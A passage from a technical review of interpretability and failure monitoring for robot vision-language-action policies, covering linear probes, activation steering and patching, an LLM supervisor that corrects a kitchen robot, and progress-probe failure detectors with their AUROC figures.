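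Even the high detection scores may not carry over to other robots. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) presents ViFailback-8B, a model that sends corrective text and visual marks to π0.5 after a failure. The model detected failures with 97.8% accuracy on ProTracer's short recordings, which come from the same collection as the model's training data. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested it on recordings from 14 sources, and its average balanced accuracy was 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

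The best of the 13 models Navasardyan and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated and the evidence may occupy only a few dozen pixels. They also found that the models were biased towards reporting success when the evidence was ambiguous. More recent general models might do better, but a camera view that doesn't show the contact will limit any of them.

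### Symbols from images alone

A model outside the policy can also produce symbolic states. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) gives a general vision-language model a list of relations, the types of object each relation accepts, and a few example images with the correct states.

The model first lists the name and type of each object in a new image, then the relations between them. The software restricts each relation to listed objects of the right type, so the model cannot output a relation between a bowl and an unlisted object. It can still be wrong about the scene, for instance by reporting that the bowl is on the plate when the bowl is beside it.

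On photographs of real blocks, Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved an F1 score of 1.000 for both objects and relations. In simulated kitchens, it scored 0.851 for relations, and a cheaper model scored 0.695. If a kitchen had 20 true atoms and the model listed 20, a score of 0.85 would mean that three listed atoms were false and three true ones were missing. Azirar and colleagues did not test LIBERO, so we cannot directly compare these figures with Lu and colleagues' probe accuracy. A live display would also have to work when the robot's moving arm hides the bowl.

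If a camera-based model can list the same atoms as a probe, the policy's activations add information about the scene only where the policy represents the scene incorrectly. They might also show where the arm will go before it moves.

| Situation | Camera-derived symbols | Activation-derived symbols | What activations add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot holds the bowl, and the policy represents it as held | grasped(bowl) is true | grasped(bowl) is true | Nothing |
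| The gripper is empty, but the policy represents the bowl as held | grasped(bowl) is false | True if the probe reads the policy's representation | The policy's error |
| The same error, but the probe recovers the real scene | grasped(bowl) is false | grasped(bowl) is false | Nothing |
| The policy is about to reach for the wrong bowl | No sign until the arm moves | The wrong bowl, if a probe can read the coming movement | An early warning |

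Lu and colleagues' probes and a camera-based model are both meant to recover the true state of the scene, so if both were perfect, the probes would add no information. Even the probes' should-move-towards atoms, which record where the arm ought to go, might not reveal that the policy was about to choose the wrong bowl.

Policies sometimes act as if the world were in a different state than it is. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robots that close the gripper in empty air, or continue to the destination after failing to pick up the object. But the researchers identify these events from the states of the robot and object, without reading activations, so an outside observer could catch them too.

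Such behaviour also doesn't prove that the policy represents the object as held. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot packed a lemon and then grasped at the air where a mangosteen would normally have been. The paper attributes this to a memorised sequence and over-reliance on the arm's own position. Its evidence came from changes to the scene, such as removing the second fruit or putting the lemon in the basket beforehand. Researchers can investigate some of a policy's reasons this way without examining the network's internals, but they need repeated trials rather than one video.

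*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) provides better evidence that a policy's estimate can differ from the world. It reports that some activations encode the policy's estimate of its wrist angle or its distance from an object. When researchers edited these estimates, the robot's behaviour shifted in the opposite direction to compensate. A camera would have shown the robot's real position, but not the altered estimate the policy was responding to.

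An operator's display could compare the probe's output with the camera-based model's and flag disagreements. Suppose the policy misrepresents whether it holds the bowl in 2% of frames, while the probe and the camera-based model each make independent errors in 5%. The two would disagree in about 11% of frames, but the policy would be wrong in only about one in six of those. The rest would come from errors in the probe or the camera-based model, so both would have to be very accurate before an operator could learn much about the policy from a disagreement.

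### RoboHarness-Zero: an observer that can intervene

*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested an outside observer that could also correct the robot. The system, RoboHarness-Zero, uses GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model, to supervise a VLA called Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in simulated kitchens. GPT-6 Astra receives three camera views, the positions of the robot's base and arm, and the gripper readings. It has no access to the VLA's activations.

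The VLA starts with the full instruction and normally keeps control. About every eight seconds, GPT-6 Astra checks whether the robot has made progress on the current step, for example by moving at least 2 cm closer to its target. If progress stalls, GPT-6 Astra can reword the instruction. After two failed physical attempts at the same step, it can write short programs that move the robot directly, then return control to the VLA. It may take over sooner if the robot drops an object or grasps the wrong one.

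In one episode, the robot had to choose a suitable tool for peeling a cucumber and put it on a cutting board. It went for a knife. GPT-6 Astra told it to place "the green-handled peeler" on the board, but it still delivered the knife. GPT-6 Astra then guided the gripper to the peeler, and the VLA completed the task.

Across 200 scenes, supervision by GPT-6 Astra raised the robot's success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%. The robot completed 37 scenes it had failed alone and failed 11 it had completed alone. Repeating the original instruction every eight seconds without GPT-6 Astra produced a 56.5% success rate, so extra prompting does not explain the gain. GPT-6 Astra intervened in 96 scenes. In 31 of them, it only reworded the instruction, and the robot succeeded in 19. In the other 65, it took direct control, and the robot succeeded in 20. Direct control usually followed harder failures, so these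 rates do not show that rewording is the better method.

Noticing trouble was rarely the main obstacle. In 48 scenes, the robot failed both with and without supervision. The system raised a stall alert in 35 of these, and GPT-6 Astra intervened in 46. Shen and colleagues caution that they did not label every real stall, so the 35 alerts do not give a detection rate. In at least one possible false alarm, GPT-6 Astra told the robot to fetch a spatula it was already using to stir corn.

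Recovery was much harder. In a separate analysis with a different supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol, the robot recovered from only 11 of 35 failed attempts at a skill. With GPT-6 Astra, the robot later completed the affected step in 20 of 35 cases where the first intervention immediately followed an error. A supervisor can direct the VLA to an object but cannot improve its grasping. When the supervisor takes over, it must also leave the robot in a position from which the VLA can continue. In five cases, the VLA failed to find or select the target after regaining control. A simpler problem occurred three times, when a corrective grasp missed and the software kept the gripper closed, which prevented another try.

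The supervision was also slow. It needed an average of 71 requests to GPT-6 Astra per scene, and waiting for the answers took 87% of the running time. A simulator can pause during these waits, but objects around a physical robot, such as a falling bowl, keep moving.

### Why did the robot take the knife?

GPT-6 Astra could see that the robot had taken the knife instead of the peeler, but the video didn't show why. The VLA may have confused the two tools, failed to detect the peeler in the drawer, or repeated a movement from training that usually ended with a knife. All three would look much the same on camera. A language model that has to give a reason could write a convincing explanation based on any of them, but nothing in the video would ensure that the explanation was faithful.

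This problem is hard to see in current scores. For ARMOR's warehouse recordings and for ProTracer, human annotators supplied the reference explanations, and a language model rated how well each answer matched them. The annotators couldn't see the policy's internal processing either. A high score therefore means the model describes a failure much as a careful human observer would. That is good evidence that the model is right about a dropped object or an early release, but not that it is right about why a policy chose the knife.

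Defenders of outside observation can argue that many repairs do not require knowing the policy's reasons. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, examined 81 failed attempts by a robot that had to move around a simulated kitchen. They used video, logs, the simulator's record of object positions, and AI-generated diagnoses that people checked. They attributed 21.0% of the failures to planning, 25.9% to navigation or where the robot's base stopped, and 53.1% to manipulation.

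Wang and colleagues then left the VLA unchanged and built a remedy for each problem. Example videos and a searchable memory of earlier images helped with planning, and new routines adjusted the base and gripper before contact. Success rose from 19% to 47% in simulation and from 5 to 13 out of 20 attempts on a real robot. If the base has stopped too far from the counter, moving it closer may work regardless of what the VLA computed. However, they had access to true object positions when diagnosing failures in simulation, and an operator of a physical robot would not.

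The reply is weaker when the right remedy depends on which error the policy made. In Shen and colleagues' tests, supervision rescued 22 of 40 cases in which the robot had failed at a task it could sometimes do, but only 6 of 20 in which it had chosen the wrong target. These samples are small, and the wrong-target scenes may have been harder in other ways. Still, a wrong target is easy to see but can be hard to correct by naming the right one. If a probe could have shown that the VLA did not distinguish the peeler from the knife, an operator might have skipped the new instruction and guided the gripper straight away.

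## Does decoded information determine what the robot does?

Shen and colleagues' robot delivered a knife although GPT-6 Astra's instruction was to fetch the peeler. A probe could have helped explain that error only if the fact it decoded had affected where the arm went. If the panel had shown the peeler as the target while the arm moved toward the knife, the operator would probably have been more confused than with no panel.

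To test whether decoded information determines what the robot does, several research groups have changed an instruction, a scene or a set of activations and checked whether the robot's behaviour changed to match. The results depend on the fact being decoded, the policy and the part of the network the probe reads.

### Told to fetch the BBQ sauce

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues deliberately recreated the peeler problem. They kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, which learn to predict video as well as actions.

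| Policy | Went for the object now named | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

In simulation, they still completed the original task in about 70% to 95% of trials, so anyone who had not read the new instruction would have thought the robots were working properly.

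Jiang and colleagues also trained linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to identify the object that the current instruction named. The probes were almost perfect on examples held back from their training. In one of the π0.5 cases, the researchers changed the target from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, and the robot took the tomato sauce under both instructions. They did not build a display for operators, but a panel based on their probes would look something like this:

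| | |
|---|---|
| **Instruction** | Pick up the BBQ sauce and place it in the basket |
| **Decoded panel** | target(bbq-sauce) = 1, target(tomato-sauce) = 0 |
| **Action** | The gripper closes on the tomato sauce |
| **What the operator would conclude** | The robot was after the BBQ sauce and mistook the tomato sauce for it |

The panel is accurate, but the conclusion drawn from it is false. An operator who believed it might move the two sauces apart, turn a label towards the camera or improve the lighting. A better conclusion is that, in this scene, the policy takes the tomato sauce whichever sauce the instruction names, so none of these changes is likely to help.

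The near-perfect score also doesn't show that the policy connected the target's name to an object in the image. The probes read activations averaged over the positions of the instruction's words. The target's name is one of those words, so a probe could recover it even if the policy had never made that connection. The probes did just as well on the models before fine-tuning on the robot tasks. An operator would learn little more from a panel entry based on these probes than from rereading the instruction.

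Jiang and colleagues looked for reasons the target's name had so little effect. By their measure, the instruction supplied 26–28% of what π0.5's action expert drew on in the LIBERO tasks and 9.7% on the real robot. In the sauce example, the network's attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce in the image. Fine-tuning had also made π0.5's activations group more by scene and less by target. The researchers say these observations do not establish a causal mechanism.

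### When the picture gives the task away

The policies do respond to language in other settings. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO-Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal. Each LIBERO-Object scene goes with one object to pick up, so the policy can often identify the task from the image alone. LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks share a scene, so the policy needs the instruction to identify the task.

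*Not All Features Are Created Equal*, by Grant, Zhao and Wang, reports the same pattern in five VLAs given an empty instruction. Each cell below shows success with the correct instruction, then with the empty one.

| Policy | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96.0% | 92.0% → 58.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 91.0% → 55.0% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
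| X-VLA | 100% → 60.0% | 98.0% → 48.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | – | 97.0% → 0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0% | – | – |

Grant and colleagues report that linear probes on the late layers of all five policies identified the type of prompt the policy had received (correct, empty, negated and so on) with over 99% accuracy. Their detailed results give 99.3% for π0.5. For OpenVLA-OFT they list a slightly different probe, which identified the task with 97.7–100% accuracy. Either way, OpenVLA-OFT's activations clearly encoded the instruction, but the policy hardly needed it on LIBERO-Object, where it succeeded in 96.0% of attempts with an empty prompt.

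The LIBERO-Goal column is the best argument on the other side. Without an instruction, these policies succeeded roughly 10% of the time, about what a policy would achieve if it always did the same one of the ten tasks. With the instruction, they succeeded in over 90% of attempts, so here the instruction must have determined which task they did. The same panel entry, decoded equally well, would therefore be a fair explanation in LIBERO-Goal and a misleading one in LIBERO-Object, and the operator could not tell from probe accuracy which situation applies.

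A drop in success does not always mean that the policy was using what the instruction says, though. SmolVLA failed all 500 LIBERO-Object attempts with an empty prompt, although the picture should have been enough, which suggests that the unfamiliar input disrupted it. When the researchers told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

### Putting a missing goal back

If the goal encoded in the activations selects the task, researchers should be able to supply a goal without an instruction by editing the activations. To test this, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words of the same length, which left most policies unable to do the chosen task. They then took the average difference between the activations under the real instruction and under the filler, and added it at one layer of the vision-language pathway. This is close to steering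 along a probe's direction, since the average difference and the probe's direction both distinguish activations recorded under different instructions.

| Policy | Filler only | Filler plus goal edit | Filler plus random edit | Real instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8% | 75% | 4% | 93% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3% | 93% | 10% | 91% |
| X-VLA | 2% | 56% | 3% | 96% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 52% | 0% | 92% |
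| OpenVLA-OFT | 20% | 27% | 20% | 100% |

In four of the five policies, the edit restored the goal, but a random edit of the same size did not. The content of the edit mattered, because adding the difference for another task almost never led the robot to complete the chosen task. The fifth policy, OpenVLA-OFT, hardly responded. It has no separate vision-language pathway, and of the five it is the most closely related to OpenVLA, which Lu and colleagues probed.

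This is some of the clearest causal evidence for any decodable fact in a VLA, but it has a limit that matters for the BBQ sauce example. The edit supplied a goal where there was none, and the researchers did not test whether it could override a different instruction or a scene that suggests a different task. They also computed each edit from runs in the same scene, so the policy could already do the task and lacked only the cue.

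The layer a probe reads also matters. In π0.5, edits worked at layers 2 and 5 of the backbone but not in an earlier pilot at layers 9 and 13. The goal is also partly readable much later, in layer 17 of the action expert, where 20 of the 1,024 numbers were enough to tell four tasks apart 71.9% of the time. When the researchers replaced these 20 numbers with the values from another task, the robot continued its own task in every attempt for three of the five pairs tested. A panel that read the goal there could therefore name the right task from numbers that no longer affected the arm. But swapping 15 numbers linked to the arm's movement had just as little effect, so these swaps may have been too small to reveal much.

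### Training a policy to make its target decodable

In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, a study of world-action models, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that policies whose targets were easier to decode also followed instructions better. This seems at first to contradict Jiang and colleagues.

Researchers began with OpenWAM, a model that mostly ignores changed instructions, and trained a second version on demonstrations in which the same starting image led to different actions under different instructions. Success in new scenes rose from 11% to 48%. They then probed both versions to test whether each image patch could be classified as part of the object named in the instruction. Averaged over layers, the probe's accuracy was 51.5% on the original model, barely better than guessing, and 77.5% on the retrained one. Across 515 instructions, success rates tended to be higher when probe accuracy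 was higher.

The two studies are compatible because their probes read different information. Jiang and colleagues' probes recovered the target's name from the words of the instruction. Ji and colleagues' probe had to find the named object in the picture, which requires the network to have connected the word with a place. A policy can encode the name perfectly but barely encode that connection. Showing operators the connection is more useful than showing them the name.

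A correlation between decodability and success could have many causes, so Ji and colleagues trained a model directly for decodability. They attached linear readouts to three layers and penalised the model whenever a readout failed to mark the object named in the instruction. This required recorded images with new instructions and labelled targets, but no new demonstrations. They removed the readouts before running the robot. The table shows success on the original LIBERO tasks and on LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that assigns new goals to familiar LIBERO scenes.

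| World-action model | New goals in familiar scenes | Original LIBERO tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | 5.1% → 65.1% | 94.0% → 89.2% |
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5% → 74.6% | 96.0% → 96.8% |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3% → 29.8% | 89.0% → 88.2% |

They also tested a real robot whose training demonstrations showed it pressing only a red button. When told to press the green or blue button, OpenWAM and LingBot-VA failed all ten trials before the extra training and succeeded in all ten after it. LingBot-VA gained much less in simulation. When the instruction changed where an object should go, its success rate fell from 14.4% to 13.2% because the robot more often failed to grasp the object.

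Training changes a network in many ways, so these gains alone do not show that the original model was using its faint target signal. Ji and colleagues therefore isolated that signal and amplified it without any training. Take a scene with objects A and B, where the model's habit is to go for B. Let Δ_A be the activations at object A minus those at object B when the instruction names A, and Δ_B the same difference when it names B. Then

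I = (Δ_A − Δ_B) / 2  and  U = (Δ_A + Δ_B) / 2

I is the part that changes with the instruction, and U is the part that stays the same, which includes the two objects' different appearance and the model's habit. If the activations are treated as single numbers, with positive values favouring A, then a Δ_A of −20 and a Δ_B of −26 give an I of 3 and a U of −23. Naming A pushes towards A by only 3, so U outweighs it and the model favours B under either instruction. Adding I eight more times would raise −20 to 4 and change the choice to A.

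In OpenWAM, U was about eight times as large as I at the measured layer. Adding 32 times I at the named object raised success on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%. When the researchers instead shifted the habit's signal onto the named object, success rose to 50.8%. So OpenWAM carried a usable signal about the target, but something stronger outweighed it. The researchers acknowledge that adding 32 times I takes the activations well outside their normal range. But it sent the robot to the object named in the instruction, which general disruption would be unlikely to do. After the decodability training, I was four times as large and pointed in nearly the same direction as before.

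Jiang and colleagues' π0.5 may contain a similar competition, but nobody has shown this. Ji and colleagues limit their account mainly to world-action models built on one family of video generators, where language enters the network differently than in π0.5.

### Which words change the predicted movement

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked more closely at how instructions affect movement in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of long LIBERO tasks and altered the instructions in five ways, from swapping in a synonym to deleting the text. Using activation patching, they ran the model on the altered instruction, replaced one layer's activations with those from a run on the correct instruction, and measured how far this moved the predicted action back towards the demonstrated one. A large shift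 means that the layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movement.

Naming an object in the instruction that was not in the scene had little effect. In GR00T N1.7, the effect was about the same as replacing the noun with a synonym. Reversing a direction, such as changing "the left plate" to "the right plate", had some of the largest effects, and deleting the instruction also had a strong effect. In GR00T N1.7, the influence of language was concentrated in the early layers of the part that generates actions. In π0.5, it was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones.

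The weak effect of object names fits Jiang and colleagues' results. The strong effect of direction words adds to them by suggesting that a decoded "left" or "right" might influence the arm more than a decoded object name. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction barely changed the overall arrangement of the activations but greatly changed the predicted movement. The share of the network's activity that information takes up is therefore not a reliable measure of how much it affects what the robot does.

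These results show an influence on the model's predictions, but they don't show understanding. Wulff and Cangelosi scored every prediction against the original demonstration, so a model that correctly turned towards the right plate would look the same as one that had become confused. They did not run the robot, and they screened most layers with a faster approximation of patching. This approximation agreed closely with actual patching for GR00T N1.7 (correlation 0.95) but not for π0.5 (0.09). For direction words in π0.5, the two methods disagreed even about whether the effect was positive or negative, so the layer-by-layer results are much less certain for that model.

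### Replaying one task inside another

An operator watching a failed grasp wants to know about position as well as the goal. Grant and colleagues' largest experiment concerns where the arm goes. Using activation injection, they recorded π0.5's activations during one task (A) and injected them into two layers of its action expert during a different task (B), while the cameras kept showing scene B.

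To score the result, they compared the direction of the robot's movement with the movements in A and in B:

s = cos(injected movement, A) − cos(injected movement, B)

The cosine is 1 when two movements point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers counted a movement as following A if s was above 0.05 and as following B if s was below −0.05. They treated anything in between as a tie and left it out of the headline rate. The table also gives rates that include ties, where a movement counts as following A whenever s is above zero.

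| Policy | Followed A, ties excluded | Followed A, ties included | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% or 39.5% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |

X-VLA's result depends heavily on how ties are counted. By the measure in the formula, 60% of its comparisons were ties. Nearly all the rest followed A, which gives the headline 99.8%. As a share of all comparisons, the rate is 39.5%, or 52.8% if the comparison uses the gripper's velocity. X-VLA rarely moved more like B than like A, but most of the time its movements were not clearly closer to either. GR00T N1.5's fall from 57.0% to 6.7% has a different cause, since few of its comparisons were ties. The lower figure uses the gripper's velocity, so the result depends heavily on what the researchers measured.

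The last column is weak evidence, because almost any large edit ruins a task. The useful comparison is with random activations of the same size. In π0.5 these also ruined performance, but they did not transfer the movement as the recorded activations did. In a test of 200 runs, 45.5% leaned towards A, about what chance would give.

These results don't necessarily show that decoded facts determine what the robot does. In π0.5, Grant and colleagues injected activations into the last two of the expert's 18 layers, just before the output. When they also reused the random numbers from which π0.5 starts generating an action, the injection reproduced the recorded action exactly. Replacing activations in those layers is nearly the same as replacing the action itself, so π0.5's 99.6% is close to guaranteed. This objection is weaker for OpenVLA-OFT, where the researchers injected activations at layers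 throughout the network.

The same doubt applies to a test on a real UR10e arm. The researchers recorded π0.5 putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one, then injected each recording while the arm was supposed to do the other task. The arm switched to stacking in 26 of 26 trials and to the toy task in 18 of 26, though it often failed to grip the toy. Without injection it never switched. The researchers then moved the object 10–15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the gripper went to the recorded position and closed on air. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order.

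Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates, which the scene selects. But the final layers of a policy that carefully tracked the object would also encode a movement to a particular place, because those layers must specify where the arm goes. Replaying them would send its arm to the old position too. Without injection, π0.5 did reach for the object in its new place. The test shows that the last layers no longer respond to where the object is, but not whether an earlier estimate of the object's position had set the movement. Ordinary runs provide better evidence of memorised positions, since π0.5's success fell from 92–98% to 8–38% when LIBERO-PRO moved the objects.

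*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes a more selective version of the experiment, designed to separate which object a policy selects from where it reaches. Suppose the instruction is to pick up the bowl, which is on the left. A researcher swaps in activations from a run with the same instruction but with the bowl on the right. If those activations only specify "the bowl", the arm should still go left. If they specify a location, it should go right. Swapping in activations from a run where the instruction names the mug tests the opposite case, in which the object changes. The distinction matters for an operator's panel because target(bowl) and a pair of coordinates can both be decodable while only one of them directs the arm.

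Decoded information that influences the robot can still mislead an operator who mistakes an estimate of the robot's state for an upcoming action, or the reverse. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that a policy compensates when researchers edit its estimate of its wrist angle. Other activations encode what the policy is about to do, and probe accuracy did not distinguish them from estimates. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, some of π0.5's motion features pushed the arm in the direction opposite to their names, possibly also because the policy was compensating.

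### Decoding the past

Some policies receive earlier camera frames as well as the current one, so their panels could include facts about what has just happened. Liao and Cao (2026) tested whether those facts affect the action in *Present but Not Remembered*. They studied two sizes of Octo, a small policy that receives two frames at a time, and CronusVLA, which stores a summary of each past frame.

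A probe could partly reconstruct the previous frame from Octo's activations, with an R² of about 0.39. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the probe might have been using information about the current frame. To test this, Liao and Cao predicted the previous frame from the current one and then trained a probe to recover only what that prediction had missed. The best R² fell to 0.019 in the smaller Octo, even after they tried 81 versions of the probe on it, to 0.015 in the larger Octo and to below zero in CronusVLA. Almost everything the probes could decode about the previous frame could therefore be predicted from the current one.

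The researchers then replaced the activations for the past frame with those from an unrelated recording. In the smaller Octo, this had a clearly larger effect than usual only when the current image was completely black. Blurring the image or covering part of it did not clearly increase the effect, and past the middle of the network the past frame made no difference. CronusVLA, by contrast, used the past frame when the current image was clear and relied on it less when the image was black. Injecting another recording's history moved its action towards that recording.

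These tests measured single predicted actions, not a robot's performance over a whole task. They also covered only what a linear probe can recover about the previous image. Liao and Cao note that a policy might still store more abstract information, such as how far the task has progressed.

### Which decoded facts have causal support

The table lists these results alongside steering experiments by Buurmeijer and colleagues and by Ahmed and colleagues, who both edited chosen features while the robot was running.

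| Decoded fact | Policies | Effect of changing it | Causal support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which task to do, early in the vision-language pathway | π0.5, GR00T N1.5, X-VLA, SmolVLA | The robot does the task without an instruction | Strong, if nothing competes with it |
| The same fact | OpenVLA-OFT | Almost none | None found |
| Which object in the image the instruction means | OpenWAM | The robot goes for the named object | Strong when amplified, weak otherwise |
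| The target's name, read from the instruction's words | π0.5, GR00T N1.7 | The robot usually keeps to the old object | Poor in scenes tied to one task |
| How to grasp, or which of two objects to take | π0.5 | The robot usually changes its grasp or choice | Strong on average |
| The arm's coming movement | OpenVLA, π0.5 | The arm moves along the named axis, backwards in π0.5 | Strong, but the direction needs checking |
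| The previous camera frame | Octo, CronusVLA | Little in Octo unless the current image is black, more in CronusVLA | Depends on the policy |
| Relations between objects, such as on(bowl, plate) | OpenVLA | Not tested | None yet |

The evidence that decoded information determines what the robot does is strongest for the robot's goal and its next movement, and weakest for facts about the scene, which make up most of Lu and colleagues' atoms. Other features can also often compensate for the loss of a feature that represents a recognisable concept. When Grant and colleagues switched off one such feature at a time, success did not change in 54% of concept-task combinations in π0.5 and 92% in OpenVLA-OFT.

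Results from one policy are also a poor guide to another. Anyone who wants to show on(bowl, plate) to an operator as a reason for the robot's movement would therefore have to edit that fact in the policy the operator is supervising, in scenes where the image alone does not determine the task.

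## Do decoded states stay accurate when the robot fails?

Even if a decoded fact such as grasped(bowl) does guide the robot, operators will look at it mainly when something has gone wrong. But Lu and colleagues trained and tested their probes only on successful attempts. Zhang and colleagues included failures in their ProbeAct tests, and the target's decoded position was at least three times as far off in failed attempts as in successful ones.

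### How a probe can learn the routine instead of the scene

In a successful attempt at the bowl task, the gripper closes and the bowl is between its fingers. A probe trained only on successes therefore has no examples of a gripper that has closed on nothing. Suppose the activations contain two signals: g, which is 1 when the gripper is closed, and b, which is 1 when the bowl is in it. The probe for grasped(bowl) computes

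z = w₁g + w₂b − 2

and passes z through the sigmoid function. In the training data g and b are always equal, so only the sum of the two weights affects the probe's output. If that sum is 4, many different probes fit the data equally well:

| Weight on "gripper closed" | Weight on "bowl in gripper" | Output after a successful grasp | Output after a missed grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
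| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

All three probes are equally accurate on successful attempts, but only the one that ignores the gripper detects the missed grasp. The training data doesn't favour that probe over the other two. Training methods that keep weights small would favour the probe that splits its weight evenly, and its output of 0.50 doesn't indicate whether the grasp succeeded.

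The arm's position can mislead a probe in the same way, because in every successful attempt the arm is holding the bowl when it is halfway to the plate. Robots often continue the task after missing a grasp. *SAFE* (2025) shows OpenVLA and a version of π0 missing a grasp and still moving on to place the object. A probe that has learned to associate the arm's position with holding the bowl would then display grasped(bowl) when the operator needs to know that the bowl is still on the table.

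### Progress Probes: decoding the routine on purpose

A probe that learns the usual course of a task can still be useful if it was built for that purpose. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, train a linear probe on π0.5's backbone to estimate how much of a task remains. They label each step t of a successful attempt of length T with

ζ = 1 − t/T

which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. A computer can work out these labels from the recordings, so nobody has to annotate them, and the method needs no examples of failure.

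While the robot runs, the monitor subtracts the expected value at that step from the decoded one:

score = decoded value − (1 − t/μ)

Here μ is the average length of a successful attempt. Suppose μ is 100 steps and the robot has reached step 60, so the expected value is 0.40. If the probe outputs 0.75, the activations resemble those from step 25 of a typical successful attempt, and the score is 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A robot that is ahead of schedule gets a negative score and never triggers the alarm.

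An attempt that is going to fail never reaches success, so the probe has no correct time remaining to output, and the decoded 0.75 can't be accurate. The alarm works as long as failures make the output deviate in some way from the expected schedule, so good failure detection isn't evidence that decoded states stay accurate during failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how well the probe predicts progress and found an R² of 0.83, but only on successful attempts.

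The monitor could also miss a failure that doesn't disrupt the schedule. For example, the gripper might miss the bowl while the arm still moves on to the plate on time. If the probe relies on the arm's position, its output at step 60 will then be about 0.40 and the score about zero.

### What the AUROC figures measure

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the monitor on 600 simulated attempts by π0.5, 100 at each of six tasks, half of them failures. They report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt has a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every failure has a higher score than every success. AUROC measures only this ranking, not the number of false alarms at the threshold an operator would use.

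The paper's introduction gives AUROCs of 0.788 in simulation and 0.78 on a real robot. Both figures measure how well the monitor separates the moments after a failure began from all other moments. When the researchers instead rated each simulated attempt by its highest score, the AUROC was 0.909. The results table gives the robot average as 0.78, but the six task scores beside it average 0.72, so the comparison below uses robot averages calculated from the task scores. For SAFE, a detector that also learns from failures, it uses the more accurate of two versions.

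| Test | Progress probe | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, whole attempts | 0.909 | 0.930 |
| Simulation, individual moments | 0.788 | 0.894 |
| Simulation, whole attempts at new tasks | 0.900 | 0.896 |
| Simulation, individual moments in new tasks | 0.794 | 0.866 |
| Real robot, individual moments | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Real robot, individual moments in new tasks | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The correction changes the ranking on the real robot. The progress probe has the best printed average of any monitor, but a version of FAIL-Detect, which flags activations unlike those in successful attempts, does slightly better going by the task scores, at 0.76. The progress probe still leads on new tasks.

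In the robot tests, a Franka arm made 20 attempts at each of six tasks. The probe did best at moving an open bag of candy, with an AUROC of 0.92, and worst at pouring coffee beans without spilling them, with 0.26. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe usually rated moments after a spill as less alarming than normal ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a spill covers so little of the image that the activations may hardly change. A robot can also spill beans and still finish pouring on time, so a schedule-based monitor would probably miss the spill. However, probes trained on other tasks reached 0.84 on the same pouring attempts, and with only 20 attempts it is hard to tell which figure is more reliable.

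The alarms also came fairly late. With the threshold set so that 5% of successful simulated attempts caused a false alarm, the probe had caught 19% of failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end.

### How much of the alarm is a clock?

The progress score includes elapsed time, which can make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose a broken probe always output 0.5. The score would still rise at every step, because the expected value keeps falling. A success that ended at step 100 would reach 0.5, while a failure that ran to step 200 would reach 1.5. If every failure ran longer than every success, this broken probe would get a perfect AUROC for whole attempts.

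*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) found a large effect of this kind in a related problem, detecting defective demonstrations. The good recordings averaged 325 steps, while the defective ones lasted 500 because the arm kept moving after it dropped the bowl. Four detection methods scored a perfect 1.000 on the full recordings. When the researchers cut every recording to 324 steps, the same methods scored between 0.44 and 0.76, although the bowl was already falling by then in 91% of the defective recordings.

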